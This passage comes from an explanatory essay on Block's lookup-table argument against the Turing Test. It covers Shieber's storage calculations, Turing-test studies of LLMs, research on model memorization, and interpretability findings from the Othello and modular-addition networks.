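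Shieber uses the same reasoning to rule out luck, such as monkeys at typewriters who happen to produce a sensible conversation. Suppose we credit a machine with a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. How likely is a machine without this capacity to respond sensibly in more than three quarters of *k* conversations that a judge picks at random?

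1. A machine that responds sensibly in only half of all conversations should fail about *k*/2 of the sample. A worse machine should fail more.
2. This machine has failed fewer than *k*/4, so it has had less than half the expected number of failures.
3. A standard result called the Chernoff bound says that the chance of falling short of an expected number *μ* by a fraction *δ* is less than e^(−*μδ*²/2).
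4. Here *μ* is *k*/2 and *δ* is 1/2, so the chance is less than e^(−*k*/16).

In 100 conversations, we would expect a machine without the capacity to fail at least 50, and the chance that it fails fewer than 25 is about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the chance that it does this well is about 1 in 10²⁷. The chance that a machine which did this well lacks the capacity is different, because it also depends on how likely we thought it was to lack the capacity before the test.

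The calculation assumes that the judge samples fairly from all possible inputs. But if the judge picked strings of characters at random, almost all of them would be gibberish, and a program that always typed "I don't understand" would do very well. So the sample has to come from conversations that a curious person might hold, and the result applies only to conversations of that kind. Real judges also don't choose their questions at random. Shieber notes that this could work in their favor, since they can use earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

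A table that had to answer only the questions in the sample could be quite small. But once the sample has shown that the machine has a general capacity, the table must hold replies for at least half of the conversations that the judge might have held. Shieber uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts, and there are about 2ⁿ texts of *n* characters. If the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits, the table runs out of space when 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰, which happens at *n* = 200 × 3.32 = 664. Shieber rounds this to 670 characters, or about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Covering only half of the conversations would let the table handle texts just one character longer.

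The figure of 10²⁰⁰ bits is deliberately generous. Shieber assumes one bit for each cube a Planck length wide, or 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic meter. He puts the volume of the part of the universe that could affect us at no more than 10⁷⁹ cubic meters, based on an age of about 15 billion years. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰, whereas the holographic principle would allow only about 10¹²⁰. Even a huge error would make little difference, because the limit on conversation length grows only with the logarithm of the storage. A universe that held 10¹²⁰⁰ bits could store conversations of only about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of talk.

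The estimate of one bit per character matters more. A table of a given size covers a shorter conversation if the judge's remarks are harder to predict than ordinary English, and a longer one if they are very predictable. Only the judge's words multiply the number of entries, so the whole exchange could take somewhat longer than a minute, but a table for an hour's conversation would still be too large to build.

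Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, removes the assumption about the age of the universe by accounting for signal travel time. A table as large as the universe would be useless, because a reply stored at its far edge would take billions of years to arrive. A larger table covers longer conversations, but its replies also take longer to fetch. Without the travel-time constraint, Shieber's updated calculation limits the test to 36.6 seconds. If the machine must be able to send a signal to the edge of its table and back before the test ends, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. The holographic principle lowers it to about 18 seconds. All these figures assume that the machine stores information as densely as physics could allow. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimeter, a machine with a radius of one mile could sustain a conversation for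 5.6 seconds.

Shieber concludes that a test this short is not a Turing Test, and that the objection from memorizing machines is therefore invalid. In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, he puts the limit at "a few seconds", which fits the mile-radius machine (5 seconds) better than the physical maximum (27 seconds), but the difference hardly matters when the test is supposed to last an hour. His conclusion holds if the objection is that an actual machine might pass by memorizing. It does not defend the neo-Turing Test conception, because a definition has to cover physically impossible machines too.

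### A definition or a piece of evidence?

Block asks whether intelligence consists in the capacity to converse. Someone who wants to know whether an actual machine thinks can ask instead whether passing the test is good evidence that it does. The philosopher James Moor defended the test on these grounds in 1976. He also saw that Turing couldn't simply replace the question about thinking with a question about his game, because we have no reason to care which machines win unless we learn something from the game about thinking in the ordinary sense.

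Evidence can be outweighed, and Moor says we would have to reconsider if we found out that a person had been operating the machine by remote control. In 1978 Douglas Stalker objected that a computational procedure explains a machine's success better than intelligence does. Moor replied that intelligence explains it at least as well. Shieber doubts that this exchange would satisfy Block, because it is hard to say whether "it is intelligent" is a better explanation than "it is looking up the replies in a table" without assuming the answer. Shieber's own calculations eliminate the full table as an explanation of any long conversation, so nobody has to decide which explanation is better in the abstract.

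In a passage that McDermott quotes, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot say that Turing had to claim only that a machine which does well in the imitation game thinks in the actual world, not in every possible world. On their view, Block's argument threatens Turing only if we mistake the test for a definition of thinking. McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't defining thinking but says he can't see what difference the possible worlds make. They matter because an impossible machine can refute a definition of thinking without weakening the test as evidence of thinking. Similarly, we can imagine a tree that grew a hundred rings overnight, but counting rings is still a good way to tell a tree's age.

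The strength of the evidence depends on more than the length of the test and the skill of the judges. Shieber points out that reading a transcript is much weaker evidence than questioning the machine yourself, because the judge may have kept to topics that the programmers had prepared. He also describes a six-line program that takes part in two tests at once and passes each judge's remarks to the other, much as a chess player can pass moves between two grandmasters. Each judge is right to think they are talking to someone intelligent, because they are talking to the other judge. The program needs almost no storage, so a limit on storage won't expose it, and the judges have to make sure that the machine is working alone.

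In his 2007 paper, Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection. He hasn't proved that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, and he allows that some other argument might show that it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that even if physics rules out lookup trees, there may be other ways to simulate intelligence without having it. No calculation about the size of the universe rules out a program that stores a great deal of text in compressed form and recombines it to suit each new question.

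## Do large language models work like Block's machine?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, it produces a token, adds it to the conversation so far and runs again on the longer text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. When Block wrote his paper, no real program could keep up an ordinary conversation for an hour. LLMs now converse with anyone, but some critics say they retrieve answers when they seem to reason. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, write that OpenAI's GPT-4 can seem like "a thought experiment come to life".

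### Passing for a person

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran a Turing Test in which each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students and some from a paid online pool. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, when the researchers had told the models what sort of person to play. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 36 and 38 percent. Judges picked ELIZA, a program from 1966, 23 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 21 percent of the time.

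These numbers are weak evidence about the models' intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given instructions, even though its parameters stayed the same. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that the models won partly by making mistakes a person would make.

Other studies disagree about whether LLMs pass the Turing test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish test in which judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, about what guessing would produce. But in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook their model for a human. They call the claims of success premature. Differences between judges may explain some of the disagreement. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) distinguishes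 friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person takes replies at face value, from aggressive probing by someone who knows what to look for.

### Too small to be a table

Someone who calls an LLM a lookup table might mean that it holds a reply to every possible conversation, as Blockhead does, or only that it has stored some of its training text and repeats it when a familiar question comes up. People who think LLMs reason say that the models compute some answers by general procedures that also work on new questions. One model could both recall stored text and compute answers, just as a person knows 7 × 8 by heart but has to work out 67 × 48.

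A large language model is far too small to store a complete table of replies to every possible input. Suppose a model has 50,000 possible tokens and the judge's side of the conversation is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words. The number of possible inputs is then 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if each reply took only one bit, the model would be too small by a factor of about 10⁴⁵⁷.

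Most of those inputs are gibberish, but the table would be too large even without them. On Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, there are still around 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, plausible texts of 400 characters. Shieber allowed his table a whole universe of storage, but a real LLM, even at one bit per reply, would run out of room once remarks reached about 44 characters, roughly the length of "What did you have for breakfast this morning?"

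This rules out only a complete table, and a model could still combine partial tables with shallow rules for adapting their contents. A model that had stored a worked solution to a puzzle about two trains, and a rule for substituting new speeds, would solve thousands of puzzles that nobody had written down but fail on one that needed an extra step. Block's smaller machine, with its ELIZA-like tricks, was such a mixture. With LLMs, we can at least try to find out how general the tricks are.

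### What models store

Millière and Buckner take the worry about stored text seriously. GPT-4's training text probably includes conversations among hundreds of millions of people. Neural networks can also memorize the labels of millions of examples, even when researchers assign the labels at random and there is no pattern to learn. Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by the New York Times, document models reproducing long passages of copyrighted text word for word. A model that does well on an exam whose questions were in its training text may be recalling the answers, like a student who found the answer key online.

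Millière and Buckner therefore treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to overturn. Animal psychologists similarly try to explain clever behavior by reflexes or conditioning before they credit an animal with thought. Millière and Buckner conclude that LLMs are more than Blockheads, because the models blend patterns from their training flexibly enough to produce new text. New text alone is weak evidence, though, since ELIZA also produced sentences that nobody had written.

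It would help to know how much a model has memorized, but that is hard to measure. A model that prints the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen it before, or may be able to multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization using compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text with the model's help. The researchers compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. If a sentence takes 50 bits to encode with the reference model but only 20 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 30 bits specific to that sentence.

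To find the upper limit on memorization, the researchers trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The amount stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, models memorized until they reached their capacity. When trained on more text, they memorized less and relied more on reusable patterns.

Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the limit of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size (the largest model in their experiments had 1.5 billion parameters), the model can memorize about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 training tokens. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of earlier results at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for very small networks that had to memorize random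 labels. At any of these rates, the model could store only a tiny fraction of its training text word for word.

A model could still memorize the most common passages, which may include the exam questions people use to test it. The patterns it learns instead of storing the rest may also be shallow. But limited space favors general procedures where they exist, because a rule for adding takes up far less room than a long list of sums.

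### Questions with no stored answer

Critics of LLMs don't always say whether they mean the task the models perform or the process they use to perform it. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this might mean only that LLMs predict which words tend to follow which, which leaves open how the network does it. It might also mean that the network draws its words from a learned table, and this is the claim that matters for Block's argument.

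Yetman tests the second reading with questions that a table couldn't cover. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. In a 2023 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on millions of games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. The network received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of the board. At its best, it proposed legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. The researchers then trained it again on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with all four openings, it still proposed legal moves 99.98 percent of the time.

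Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick altered a familiar problem instead. They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired the numerical codes computers use for colors with the colors' names, all from one part of the spectrum. Then they asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34 percent of the time. Since those pairings might have been in the model's training data from the Web, they also rotated the names, so that every code got a new name but neighboring colors stayed neighbors. The model scored 36 percent. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13 percent. Even the higher scores are low, allowing for strict marking that counted "wine" as wrong for "dark red". But if the model had been relying on stored pairings, the rotation should have lowered its score about as much as the shuffle did.

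A defender of the lookup table can let it match inputs approximately instead of exactly. Yetman describes an English–French translator that sorts words by the pairs of letters in them. It has no entry for "kitty", but "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so it answers *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a system uses representations, meaning internal states that carry information about something and help to produce reliable behavior. That is a fair answer to anyone who says that LLMs represent nothing. It helps less with Block's question, because the translator also has representations, and few would say that it has the "richness" of processing that Block wanted. Yetman takes no position on whether an LLM's representations amount to thoughts.

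Open problems in mathematics are a harder test. No training text contains a solution that nobody has found yet, so a system that solves such a problem can't have stored the whole answer. It could have stored many of the lemmas and techniques, as human mathematicians do, but it would still have to find a combination that works.

All of this evidence is behavioral, and if Block is right, behavior alone can't show whether LLMs work like his machine. A large enough table would pass every one of these tests. If it had come into existence by accident, it could even contain the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. We can dismiss the possibility that an LLM is such a table because we know roughly how big LLMs are and what kind of text they were trained on, but those are facts about the machines, not their replies. Given those facts, an unfamiliar problem is a good test, and the less it resembles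 the training text, the better the test.

### Inside the network

Block's view, psychologism, holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. Evidence about a model's internal workings is therefore more direct than evidence from its behavior, and researchers can inspect a neural network far more thoroughly than a brain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) rely on research of this kind to answer the charge that language models just memorize.

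One of their examples is the Othello network. As it reads a list of moves, it produces activations, temporary numbers that depend on the input. Li and colleagues trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. So the activations carry information about the board, though the network might not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers edited the activations to fit a different board, and the network's choice of moves changed accordingly.

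Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson said that Blockhead is mindless because its earlier states play the wrong part in producing later ones. The Othello network does better on this point because it forms a record of the board from the earlier moves, and that record helps produce the next move. Blockhead keeps track only of its place in the tree, so it has no record of any single square that an experimenter could change.

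The other example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. Early in training, it got every question in its training set right but did badly on the rest, so it was evidently memorizing. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it did well on the questions it hadn't seen. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by combining rotations around a circle. Further training then removed the parts of the network that had stored the memorized answers.

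McDermott imagined turning a program that works out its answers into a table. Here training did the reverse, turning something like a table into such a program. The network answered every training question correctly throughout, so an examiner who asked only those questions would not have noticed the change. This is a small, real case of the difference that Block said behavior could hide. But an examiner could detect the difference by asking new questions, because the network had memorized only part of the table.

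Each network learned one narrow task, and neither shows how a commercial LLM answers a question about tax law or grief. A large model may compute some answers, recall others and piece together the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein claim only that LLMs have internal representations of the world. They leave open whether LLMs have beliefs and desires, chiefly because slightly rewording a question can greatly change how an LLM behaves.

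Rapaport doubts that the process matters much. He quotes Dummett's remark about a robot that behaves like a speaker, and says that LLMs seem to be such robots. He adds that critics who say an LLM "really" just predicts tokens should remember that a brain "really" just fires neurons. He is right that a description at that level doesn't settle whether a brain or an LLM is intelligent. But whether a network looks up a sum or works it out is a different question, and the modular addition study shows that it can be answered.

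Block's recent remarks are about consciousness. In January 2026, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that we may have machines with access consciousness but no phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness means that information is available throughout a system for thinking, deciding and reporting, while phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience. On his view, then, an LLM that felt nothing could still reason, but this leaves open whether any LLM reasons.

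### Intelligence per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to quantify the contrast between memorizing and computing. The paper defines a system's intelligence density as log₂ *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict another.

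For example, a multiplication table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries of about 7 bits, so *C* is 70,000. Since log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3, the density is roughly 0.0002. The ordinary schoolbook method needs a table of single-digit products and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all. For two-digit numbers, its density is 13.3 / 800, or about 0.017. The same 800 bits are enough for hundred-digit numbers, which raises the density to about 0.83. Choi says a system memorizes if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and *knows* a subject if a fixed description covers more and more cases without limit.

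Blockhead scores very low on this measure. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and a table with a reply of about 1,300 bits for each needs about 10⁴⁰³ bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 10⁴⁰⁰, which is about 1,300, by the size of the table gives a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Choi classifies both LLMs and human brains, unlike Blockhead, as systems that know.

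The proposal is similar to Dennett's ban on exponential explosions, and Block's old reply applies to it. Anyone who counts the bits inside a system has already agreed that intelligence depends on more than behavior. As a definition of intelligence, the proposal also ranks a short program that can only add above a person at addition. The program counts as knowing addition in the same sense as a person does, and because its description is so much shorter than a brain's, its density on that task is far higher. Choi accepts this and attributes the brain's low score to its breadth. But then density measures how compactly a system does a task, and an adding program can score higher than a mathematician without thinking at all.
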